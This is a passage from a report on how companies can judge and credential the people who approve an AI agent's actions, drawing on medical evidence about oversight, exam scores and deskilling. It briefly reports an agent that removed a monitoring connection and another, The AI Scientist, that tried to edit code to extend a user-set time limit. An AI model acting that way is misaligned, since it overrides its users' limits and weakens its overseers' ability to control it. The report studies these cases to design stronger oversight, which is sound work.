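Any other difference between the lists blocks the change. The engineer only has to confirm that the single entry in braces is what the analyst needs, and doesn't have to understand a clever command. The software must calculate both lists from the database, not from the agent's description of them.

This approach needs a statement of success that people can understand and that covers everything they care about. Business requirements rarely cover everything. The formula above would not detect a change that switched off a log but left permissions the same. A check against the reference version would even have rewarded OpenAI's migration agent for removing the monitoring connection.

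Still, computers can often check the work where people most need the help. Newsroom America notes that training has improved models quickly in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. Models have improved less where no such check exists, so people are more likely to be able to judge that work themselves. The difficult cases are those where an automatic test covers the task but not its side effects.

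### Using another AI to help the reviewer

A second AI system can read more than a person and doesn't tire. As of late 2026, such reviewers are useful, but their measured error rates are too high for the most dangerous actions. In the approval-screen experiment, for example, the software that described each action's consequences missed 10.8% of violations.

How the company uses those findings makes a large difference. If a person sees only the actions that the software flags, the combined miss rate can't fall below 10.8%, however good the person is. If the person reviews everything, they have to catch most of what the software missed. To meet a 2% limit, their miss rate on those actions can be at most

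0.02 ÷ 0.108 = 18.5%

It may be unrealistic to expect people to catch the violations that the software misses, because those are probably hard for people too. Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much either, since models tend to make the same mistakes. METR's results on philosophical arguments suggest further caution when reviewers must judge whether an action is wise rather than whether it works.

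An AI reviewer is more useful if it produces evidence that a person can check. If it only warns that a permission change is "high risk", the engineer has to trust the reviewer instead of the agent, whereas the engineer could check a list of 14 employees who would gain access to payroll. Sutherland used Anthropic's programming agent to run checks on the Riemann proof, but readers don't have to trust the agent's opinion of the mathematics, because other people can run the same checkers.

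Companies can test an AI reviewer much faster than they can test a person. Software could get through the 149 seeded errors in a day, while an engineer would need 75 weeks. The test can even include faults that no colleague could have found, because the tester knows where they are. But it covers only the faults that someone thought to insert, and the company has to repeat it after every update to the reviewer.

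### Withholding the action or making it reversible

A company can refuse an action that nobody can judge. This is sensible when the benefit is small, such as a faster query on a database that already works well. Refusing can be a bad choice when people need the service. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours. Refusing to let an AI treat them protects them from its mistakes but may leave them with no care.

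Making an action reversible lets the company judge its effects afterwards, if someone notices the harm in time. Let q be the chance of that, U the loss if the company undoes the action in time, and L the loss otherwise. With a share p of actions harmful, the average loss per action is

p × (q × U + (1 − q) × L)

For permission changes, the company assumed a p of 1%, an L of £50,000 and a tolerated loss of £10. If undoing a bad change in time still costs £500, q has to be at least 99%. A reset button alone would leave q far below that. The company would also have to watch for unusual downloads or failed programs as soon as the change took effect, and block large downloads during a trial period. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the useful safeguard there is to test the change on invented data first.

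### The dispute over mandatory physician review

Doctors disagree about whether a person should review every AI decision. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that a doctor who checks an AI's work is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" once the AI is consistently better. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some cognitive medical tasks by 2030.

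Emanuel and colleagues' main evidence, as Medical Economics describes it, is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) cites a medical comparison in which GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while doctors using it reached 76%. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that adding a person can make results worse because experts often distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and because doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to check it.

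The mechanism is easy to express with the approver's miss rate m and false veto rate f. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always supplies the right one, review reduces errors only if

p × (1 − m) > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the share of answers the doctor corrects, and the right side is the share the doctor changes from right to wrong. In the knee-scan experiment described earlier, the AI was wrong about 9% of the time, and the clinicians gave the right answer in about two thirds of those cases. Their review would therefore reduce errors if they changed fewer than about 6.6% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. They changed under 1%, so their review helped. If the AI had been wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold would have been about 0.7%, and the same clinicians might have increased the number of errors.

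The evidence that medicine has reached that point is weaker than the argument. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which suggests that having doctors check the AI's work may be useless, but not that it does harm. Emanuel and colleagues also exclude radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. In one study they cite, an AI made about four times as many correct diagnoses as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

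Most of the studies used simulated or written cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that better performance on such tasks may not make patients healthier. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how AI would perform alone. A reader commenting on an essay by the oncologist Prasad argues that most studies start from a complete and accurate case that someone has already assembled, so the doctor has few false premises to correct. In a real clinic, the patient's record may be wrong, and the doctor may be the only person who questions it.

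Epocrates notes that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Prasad still finds the central claim plausible, and remarks that such interests are common in *JAMA*. The age of the studies mostly strengthens the authors' case, because developers have since replaced the models with stronger ones.

The American Medical Association takes the opposite position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In its framework, the association says that individual tasks will change but that doctors remain responsible for clinical judgement, human connection and the proper use of technology. On this view, patients need someone who is accountable for their care, and software doesn't become accountable by scoring well on tests.

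That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but not to make that person review every decision. A hospital director is responsible for thousands of prescriptions without reading them. The director's job is to choose the staff, set limits and stop work that goes wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's argument that many clinicians are poorly placed to review individual AI recommendations because they are rushed, inclined to trust the machine and unfamiliar with how AI fails. Making them review every recommendation would give patients a named person to hold responsible, but might not improve their care.

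The case against mandatory review is weaker at an approval gate than in diagnosis, because blocking a sound permission change usually only delays someone's work, while replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one harms the patient. Suppose an engineer catches two thirds of harmful changes and blocks 10% of sound ones. If 1% of changes are harmful, the engineer blocks about 15 sound changes for every harmful one and so makes more wrong decisions than the agent would alone. But if a harmful change costs £50,000 and a needless delay costs £100, the review still prevents about £330 of losses per change for about £10 in delays. The review is therefore worthwhile, although an engineer who misses a third of harmful changes should not be the sole approver. In urgent medicine, the harm from wrongly blocking treatment can outweigh the benefit of review, since withholding a clot-dissolving drug from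 a stroke patient may do as much damage as giving it wrongly.

### What an approver can still judge

When no available person can judge an action's technical merits, people can still judge its purpose, who has the authority to allow it, and how much risk to accept. Like the experts' work on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, these judgements settle what the agent should achieve, and other checks are needed to show whether it has.

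To judge an action's purpose, the approver can ask what the requester needs and whether the action goes beyond that. An analyst's manager may not be able to read a database command, but can say that the analyst needs last quarter's invoices and has no reason to see salaries. Software can then compare that answer with the access the command would grant.

Authority to approve an action depends on who would bear its consequences. The person who asks for a repair, for example, shouldn't decide whether to switch off the security team's alerts. An approver who doesn't know how to write code can still recognise that an action affects another team and pass the decision to that team. To do this, the approver needs a reliable list of the systems the action touches.

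The finance director, who failed the test for permission changes, can still properly help decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an agent proposes to rebuild the company's payment system in a way nobody on staff fully understands. The director can't judge whether the code is correct. But if an outside test gives a 1% chance of a day's outage, and an outage would cost £200,000, the director can decide whether the expected saving justifies an average loss of £2,000 and whether the company could survive the outage. If nobody can estimate the chance, the director can still limit the loss by moving 1% of payments to the new system first.

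The director could judge the purpose, the authority and the risk correctly and still approve a program with a fatal bug, so the company shouldn't count the director's approval as a technical check when it calculates the miss rate. The company also needs a machine check, a tested AI reviewer or a working way to undo the action. If it has none of these and couldn't absorb the worst loss, the director should refuse.

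## Whether qualifications predict performance, and for how long

When a company clears an engineer to approve permission changes requested by an AI agent, it predicts how the engineer will handle future requests. Training programmes make a similar prediction about every doctor they graduate, and researchers in the United States have checked it by linking doctors' exam scores and supervisors' ratings to their patients' later outcomes. Good exam scores predicted fewer deaths, but supervisors' ratings usually didn't. Even a qualification that predicts performance well at first may stop doing so if AI takes over the work that kept the person in practice.

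### Exam scores and supervisors' ratings

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared two measures of 6,898 new hospitalists, who are doctors specialising in the care of inpatients. One was the rating each doctor's training programme gave them on ACGME's milestones at the end of residency. The other was their score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam. The researchers then examined 455,120 hospital stays by these doctors' patients, whose median age was 79.

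Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8.0% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than among patients of those in the bottom quarter (interval 3.1% to 13.0%). At the average death rate, that is about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower (5.7% to 13.0%). After 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5% and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

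Supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died 2.7% more often than those of low-rated doctors, but chance could easily produce that difference (the interval runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more). The rating for medical knowledge alone was no better a predictor.

Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, so their finding about exam scores doesn't simply reflect good doctors taking jobs at good hospitals. Hospitalists tend to treat whoever arrives on their shift, whereas surgeons can choose which operations to leave to a resident, so selection is probably a smaller problem here than in the studies of surgical autonomy.

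Gray works for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its exam is useful. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes Landon, a co-author at Harvard, as saying that the exam measures knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". The study can't establish that the knowledge causes the better outcomes, because doctors who score well may also be more careful or diligent.

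A company can use a test to choose approvers without knowing why it works, as long as high scorers make better decisions. The reason matters if the company starts coaching people for the test. If high scorers did well because they were careful, coaching could raise everyone's scores without making anyone more careful, and the scores would then be worse at predicting who makes good decisions.

### Ratings that predicted complications in some programmes

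Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) had more success predicting performance from supervisors' ratings in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*. They followed 327 newly trained vascular surgeons through 4,213 repairs of aneurysms, or dangerous bulges, in the body's main artery. Major complications, such as a stroke, another operation or death, followed 9.5% of the repairs.

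Six months before graduation, each surgeon's programme had rated them from 1 to 5 on 31 items, with 4 meaning ready for unsupervised practice. Smith and colleagues averaged the ratings on the 15 items that a panel of experts had picked as most relevant to this operation. They separated each programme's average from how far each surgeon scored above or below it, because some programmes grade more generously than others.

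A higher rating than one's fellow trainees predicted fewer major complications only in programmes with low averages. If a is the programme's average, the model's odds ratio for each extra point is

0.50 × 3.35^(a − 3.5)

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio for a major complication, per extra point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.29 |
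| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77 to 2.00 |

The halved odds in the top row are for an extreme comparison. Three quarters of the institutions had averages of 3.77 or more, so a programme averaging 3.50 is unusually strict. A full point is also a very large gap, about three times the standard deviation of surgeons' distances from their programme's average. In a programme that strict, a surgeon one standard deviation above the average would have about 21% lower odds of a major complication.

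The estimate of how much the effect varies between programmes is uncertain too. The interval around the 3.35 runs from 1.03 to 10.92, and half of the surgeons contributed eight repairs or fewer. The paper lists ACGME, which runs the milestones, among its authors' affiliations. So in both studies, at least one author was affiliated with the organisation whose measure worked. That is a reason to want independent replication, though it doesn't make either result wrong.

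Other studies of surgeons' ratings are mostly discouraging. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, cite research on general surgeons that found no link between ratings six months before graduation and deaths or complications within 30 days of an operation. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures in General Surgery*, pooled 16 studies. Milestone ratings correlated at 0.59 with assessments of entrustable professional activities, at 0.39 with an exam that residents take during training, and at −0.08 with patient outcomes, which was not significantly different from zero. Supervisors typically produce both the milestone ratings and the entrustment assessments, so the 0.59 may mainly show that supervisors are consistent in their own judgments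 and agree with each other.

Chen and colleagues found that ratings of trainee doctors can predict what patients later think of them. They linked the ratings of 1,349 doctors, mostly in family medicine, to 87,885 patient surveys from the doctors' first year of practice. The best possible overall score came from 83.2% of patients whose doctors had been rated 3.5 or higher for communication, compared with 79.7% of patients whose doctors had lower ratings. The gap is small, but its interval, 2.0 to 5.1 percentage points, excludes zero. The sample is less than 3% of the trainees who had ratings, because most went to work at places that did not collect these surveys.

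### Lenient grades and narrow scales

Gray and colleagues' results for medical knowledge are the most useful clue to why ratings often fail to predict performance. The exam and the knowledge rating covered the same subject and the same doctors, and the researchers compared both with the same patients' outcomes, but only the exam predicted deaths. The subject can't explain that difference, so the cause is probably how supervisors give ratings.

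One likely problem is leniency. In *Longitudinal Reliability of Milestones-Based Learning Trajectories in Family Medicine Residents*, 74% of 3,872 residents were rated at or above the level for unsupervised practice on every item when they graduated. Many presumably deserved those ratings. But Chen and colleagues suggest that programme directors may treat that level as a requirement for graduation, although ACGME only recommends it. If a resident falls short, a director who believes this has to either rate them generously or hold back someone they have taught for three years.

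Ratings can't distinguish the best trainees from the worst if nearly everyone gets the same one. Smith and colleagues suggest that programmes with low averages may have been more wary of inflated grades and used more of the scale, which would explain why those programmes' ratings predicted complications. *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (2024) supports this explanation. Among 278 general surgeons, final ratings barely differed between trainees, and ratings from 12 to 18 months before graduation better predicted how patients fared. However, the researchers gave their model 120 features of the ratings to choose from, so some of the predictors may be due to chance.

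An evaluation form with 18 scores may contain little more information than a form with one. *Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents* found that supervisors at one anaesthesiology programme gave a resident the same score on every item in an average of 51% of evaluations. *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies* argues that supervisors form one overall impression and translate it into many separate scores.

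Ratings also seem to predict outcomes better when they measure something close to the outcome. Smith and colleagues picked items relevant to one operation, and Chen and colleagues compared ratings of communication with patients' accounts of it. The study of general surgeons, in which ratings failed to predict outcomes, covered a broader range of work. Similarly, a knowledge exam is probably closer to a hospitalist's job, which is largely diagnosing and choosing treatment, than to a surgeon's.

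These studies can't show that ratings are useless, because they include only doctors who finished training. In the family medicine study, 10% of residents did not graduate on schedule. If low ratings helped programmes hold back dangerous trainees, the ratings protected patients even if they didn't predict which graduates would perform better.

For the example company, a test with seeded errors should predict an engineer's performance better than a manager's rating would, because the test closely resembles the job and has known answers. If the company also wants the manager's opinion, it should ask months before anyone decides whether to clear the engineer, because a manager who urgently needs another approver has an incentive to rate generously.

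### What raters know and whom they rate

An approver's reputation could influence an assessment before it begins. Humphrey-Murto, D’Aoust and colleagues (2025), in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, tested this with 57 experienced raters at five Canadian universities. All watched the same five videos of one resident, who followed a script written to show average performance. Beforehand, 19 raters read that he had been excellent, 19 read that he had been weak, and 19 read nothing about him.

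Reading praise or criticism of a resident beforehand made no significant difference to the ratings. Raters who had read criticism gave the highest average rating, 3.62 on a five-point entrustment scale, compared with 3.42 among those who had read praise and 3.26 among the rest.

The experiment was too small to settle the question. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues had chosen a sample size suited to detecting a large effect, and later estimated that they would have needed close to 200 raters per group to detect the differences they saw. They also cite earlier experiments in which raters did move towards what they had heard, including one in which raters heard only that the resident was "above-average" or "below-average". A company can easily avoid the risk by not telling an assessor what colleagues think of the candidate.

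The video affected the ratings much more than the information did. Every performance was scripted to be average, but the mean entrustment rating ranged from 2.84 for one patient to 3.91 for another. If an assessor watches an engineer review a single request, the rating may therefore depend as much on the request as on the engineer's ability.

Raters can also treat some groups unfairly. In *Adoption of Internal Medicine Milestone Ratings and Changes in Bias*, Gray, Lipner and colleagues (2024) compared supervisors' ratings of medical knowledge with certification exam scores for 59,835 residents. Between 2008 and 2013, supervisors rated Black and Latino residents 0.40 standard deviations lower than US-born white residents with similar exam results and backgrounds. The gap was 0.24 for US-born Asian residents and 0.36 for Asian residents born elsewhere.

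After programmes adopted milestones in 2014, the gap fell below 0.15 for every group except US-born Black residents, whose gap was still 0.26 (interval 0.17 to 0.36). If a company cleared everyone rated above average, a gap of that size would reduce an average candidate's chance of being cleared from 50% to about 40%, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

The study assumes the exam is a fair measure, and other changes around 2014 may have helped narrow the gaps. Milestones may have reduced bias by making supervisors consider specific behaviour. But fairer ratings aren't necessarily better predictors, since hospitalists' milestone ratings did not predict deaths among their patients.

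### How supervising wears away skill

People who start supervising an AI system often stop doing the work that taught them to judge it. *Ontological deskilling* describes the usual account of how this weakens a skill: people lose chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. For example, an engineer who writes a database command finds out quickly if it gives an analyst the wrong access, but one who approves an agent's command may never see the result.

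*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, argues that overseers lose more skill as an AI system improves. The organisation gives the system more of the work, so the overseer gets less practice just as the remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually becomes less able to notice what a contract has left out. The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the effect.

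*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates three kinds of harm to skill, all of which could affect the example company.

- Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has. The senior engineer could forget how database roles inherit permissions after a year of not setting them up.
- Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill. A junior engineer who joins after the agent takes over may never write a permission change at all.
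- Mis-skilling is learning the wrong thing from the AI. If the agent routinely proposes roles that are slightly too broad, its approvers may come to think of them as normal.

A company that relies on experienced staff may not notice never-skilling for years, because its current approvers learned the work before it began using the agent. Their replacements will have to learn the work some other way.

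### Colonoscopy after AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Doctors then used AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it.

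The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

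| Doctors | Without AI, before exposure | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. In the final phase, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but they were also seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease.

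Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect AI help in their next examination may search less actively in the current one, and the habit may fade once the help is gone. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on, which suggests how such a habit might form.

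However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a serious loss among experienced doctors. Their odds ratio for detection after exposure was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a drop as the one in Poland.

The Polish study also has weaknesses. Researchers did not assign the before and after periods at random, and Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent searching, which can strongly affect detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against blaming AI alone. The patients' sex can't explain the drop, though, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly.

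*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. Together, the two trials suggest that a temporary loss of attention is more likely than a permanent loss of skill, but they are too small to establish either.

A manager would also struggle to spot the loss in one person's records. The average doctor in the Polish study performed about 34 unaided examinations after AI arrived. That doctor would have found adenomas in nine or ten of them at the old rate and seven or eight at the new rate, a difference that could easily be luck.

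### From doing the work to approving it

The doctors in most of these studies were treating patients themselves, so not all the results apply to approvers. The weaknesses of ratings probably do, because leniency and overall impressions come from the person giving the rating, and a manager rating an approver is as prone to them as a surgeon rating a resident.

The 8% difference in deaths doesn't apply in the same way to approving agent actions, because someone who knows a subject well can still review carelessly. For example, a database exam wouldn't test whether an engineer checks a role that the agent describes as harmless.

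Colonoscopy is closer to approving in one respect, because both involve searching for an occasional problem among many normal cases. But the Polish researchers measured how doctors performed without AI, and an approver always has the agent's proposal to look at. Neither trial measured whether doctors who had lost some unaided skill also became worse at catching the software's mistakes, which is the loss that matters for an approver.

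In one study in Sánchez's review, doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled when a model gave them wrong recommendations. A certificate from an AI awareness course is therefore weak evidence that an approver can catch an agent's errors, even if the course was good.

### Renewing a qualification

Doctors certified by ABIM have to keep proving their knowledge. According to ABIM, most can either pass an exam every ten years or answer questions every quarter for five years. The quarterly version has up to 30 open-book questions and gives immediate feedback, so doctors also learn from it. Each year, doctors meet the requirement for 98–99% of the certificates due for assessment. A requirement that nearly everyone meets can remove a few people who have fallen far behind, but it can't show much about how the rest differ.

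The scores may be more informative. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which those in the top quarter on the quarterly test had 4.1 fewer patient deaths within seven days per 1,000 hospital stays than those in the bottom quarter. A later study, summarised in Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026), found that doctors with higher scores also provided less low-value care.

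Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* objects that the patients in the hospitalist study were treated in the two years before their doctors took the test. The doctors had also chosen this form of assessment, and three of the study's authors worked for ABIM. The timing seriously weakens the claim that renewal testing makes doctors better, since a test can't have helped patients treated before it. It matters less if the claim is only that good doctors tend to score well. Sensible Medicine proposes a randomised trial comparing the test with ordinary continuing education, which would address the first claim.

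An approver's qualification can go out of date because the person or the agent has changed. The example company has three main ways to deal with this, and they protect against different losses.

#### Reserved manual work

The company could have its senior engineer write some permission changes without the agent. The World Economic Forum article recommends this kind of practice and compares it to pilots flying regularly without autopilot. If the engineer wrote two of the 20 weekly changes, they would write about 100 a year.

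As a variation, the engineer could draft a change before looking at the agent's version. This takes a few minutes and gives the engineer something to compare with the agent's proposal. It also discourages waiting for help, a habit that may have affected the Polish doctors. Junior engineers need manual work even more, because they have no earlier skill to preserve. But writing commands by hand won't teach anyone about a new kind of mistake the agent has started to make.

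#### Recent-practice rules

Alternatively, the permission could lapse if the engineer hasn't used it for a set period, as Utrecht's permission for routine check-ups does after a year. Software can easily apply such a rule, which sensibly covers people who return from long leave or a different job.

An ordinary rule requiring recent practice would not have caught the problem in Poland, because all 19 doctors were performing colonoscopies throughout, including many without AI. An approver could likewise meet such a rule by approving 400 requests without reading them. The rule would be stricter if it counted only changes the approver had written or test cases they had judged, but it would still measure activity rather than performance.

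#### Retesting after a model update

Of the three, only retesting directly measures whether an approver can still do the job. It also works when the approver's skills haven't changed but the agent's mistakes have. Deciding how often to retest is difficult because the full test of 149 seeded errors could take 75 weeks, and the agent's developer may release several updates in that time.

A short test with 14 seeded errors would probably reveal a rise in the miss rate to 20%, but it could easily fail to detect a smaller rise. An engineer whose miss rate had risen to 5%, well above the company's limit, would still have a 49% chance of a perfect score. An engineer with an acceptable miss rate of 1.5% would have a 19% chance of missing at least one error. An engineer who misses an error on the short test should therefore take a longer test and work with a second reviewer in the meantime, rather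 than lose the permission immediately.

The test has to use errors from the new version of the agent. If the company reuses the old cases, the engineer may remember them, and those cases won't cover what the update changed. So someone has to study the new version before the company can design a fair test for its approvers.

If the company can adopt only one remedy, retesting is the best choice. The company can also learn what else people need from the errors they miss. An engineer who overlooks inherited permissions probably needs to write more changes by hand. One who understands the permissions but accepts the agent's false summary needs practice checking the agent's claims.

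## Making an approver's credential explicit and auditable

An engineer's test results protect a company only if the software that sends out approval requests can look them up. An approval credential is a dated record of which risk classes a named person may approve, and on what evidence. The software can check it before an agent acts, and an auditor can check it months later. Without this record, the example company would depend on somebody remembering that the senior engineer passed a test last spring, and that the test used an older version of the agent.

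### What the record contains

The table shows a credential for the company's senior engineer, here called Helen Marsh. Its details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Helen Marsh, senior engineer, staff number 212 |
| Actions covered | Permission changes on the customer database (Approve class) |
| Exclusions | Changes to the agent's own access, changes that affect security logs or monitoring, and changes Marsh requested |
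| Agent and version | Operations agent 4.1, with the instructions and tools in use on 1 June 2026 |
| Supervision level | 4: Marsh decides alone, and an outside database specialist reviews a random 5% of decisions afterwards |
| Powers and limits | Marsh may approve or reject a change or stop the agent, and reviews at most eight changes a day |
| Evidence | On version 4.0, Marsh caught 199 of 199 seeded errors and wrongly blocked 9 of 180 sound requests. On version 4.1, she caught 14 of 14 seeded errors. The specialist observed six reviews |
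| Issuer | The operations director, on the specialist's written advice |
| Dates | Valid from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027, and entered in the register on 29 June 2026 |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Failing a full retest, six months without practice, a change of job, or knowingly approving an excluded change |

The evidence field shows a weakness that the word "qualified" alone would hide. On version 4.0, Marsh caught 199 errors out of 199, which shows with 95% confidence that her miss rate was below 1.5%. On version 4.1, she has faced only 14 errors, enough to show only that her miss rate is below about 20%. The company has decided that the two versions are similar enough for the older result to count, and an auditor who disagrees can identify that decision and dispute it.

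The version field has to cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model, and the company may not know when its supplier updates the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank on software that ranks job applicants using another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), they warn that the builder of such software may lack technical information about the model, and that the organisation using the software may then struggle to oversee it. A company can reduce this problem by requiring its supplier to give notice of updates, or by staying on a fixed version until its approvers have taken a new test.

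The date of entry matters because someone could backdate a credential. Suppose Marsh's credential lapsed, she went on approving changes for two weeks, and the company then renewed it with a start date before the lapse. The register would show no gap. If it also recorded when somebody made each entry, and never overwrote old entries, the gap would remain visible.

If any admitted mistake could cost Marsh her credential, she would have a good reason not to report one. The example therefore lists a failed retest and a deliberate breach as grounds for withdrawal, but not an honest error that she reports herself.

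#### The cost of keeping it up to date

Credential records will become paperwork if the evidence field contains only "completed oversight training". A useful entry names a test that approvers can do badly on, and gives the date and the result.

Keeping such entries current takes little time. A short retest might contain 14 harmful requests and 14 sound ones. At ten minutes each, it would take Marsh under five hours, or about 28 hours a year if the agent has six substantial updates. Those hours would cost the company far less than leaving permission changes unreviewed, which would cost an average of £500 per change, or about £500,000 a year at 20 changes a week. The company doesn't need credentials for actions that the agent can safely take without approval.

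### The audit test

For every approval in the log, an auditor asks whether this person held a credential for this class of action and this version of the agent at that time, and whether they saw enough to decide. In practice, this means checking six things:

1. The approver used their own account, and nobody else could have used it.
2. Their credential covered the action, and none of its exclusions applied.
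3. It covered the agent's version.
4. It was in force at that moment and already in the register.
5. The approver was working within the stated supervision level and workload.
6. The approver had the information needed to judge the action.

Software can check most of the first five for every request, and should do so before the request reaches anyone. Blocking an unqualified person's approval is much more useful than discovering it in an audit three months later.

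The second check relies on the software having classified the action correctly. If the software classifies a permission change as a routine search, no approver will see it and the log will contain no failed approval. The auditor therefore has to randomly sample all the agent's actions, including those that ran without a request for approval, and independently reclassify them.

#### Whether the approver saw enough

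The sixth check is harder, because a log can contain everything relevant without the approver having seen any of it. Passi and Singh point out that the records of an agent's work are often scattered across its plans, tool calls and memory. Linking to them all shouldn't count as showing them to the approver, just as the 7,230-word exchange about presidents' birthplaces wouldn't have shown a user why the agents chose their answer.

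For each class of action, the company should list what the approver needs to see. For a permission change, that could be the exact command, the current permissions, everyone who would gain or lose access, and the original request. The software should save what was on the screen when the approver decided, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

The user's original limits belong on that list too. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, an agent Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An approver who saw only "update experiment settings" could easily have agreed to the change. Seeing that the user had set the limit would have given them a reason to refuse.

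An auditor can test whether a saved screen was sufficient by showing it to another qualified person without revealing the original decision. If that person can't tell from the screen whether the action is safe, the approval fails the test, even if it happened to be correct. Because this takes time, the company would test only a sample. If 59 randomly chosen approvals all pass, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its approvals would fail.

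A saved screen can't show that the approver read it, so the company still needs seeded errors.

#### Protecting the log

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that organisations must be able to show human oversight of each action an agent takes, not only of the model. The post, which also promotes an open-source tool, proposes a record that links the action, the agent, the decision and the evidence for the decision. The proposed record does not include who approved the action or whether that person was competent to approve it.

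Its suggestion for protecting the record is still useful. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates the code. If someone alters entry 50, its code no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 51, so the change is visible. However, a person who controls the whole log could alter entry 50 and recalculate every later code. The company can prevent this by sending the latest code to someone outside every day, such as its auditor.

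In the comments, Remy Wehrung objected that recording an agent's actions doesn't explain why anyone gave it the power to take them, and that organisations should also "justify every delegated authority". Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replied that such a justification is only the organisation's word about itself unless others can check what the agent did. The same applies to approvers, so an auditor needs both the credential, which records why the company trusted Marsh with a decision, and the log, which shows what she did with that trust.

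#### Limits on watching staff

Planting errors and saving screens shows an employer in detail how well a person concentrates. Staff may reasonably worry that a test meant to protect customers will be used in their pay reviews. Under European and British data protection law, test results about a named employee are personal data, so the company needs a lawful purpose for collecting them and can't keep them indefinitely. In Germany, a works council also has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' performance.

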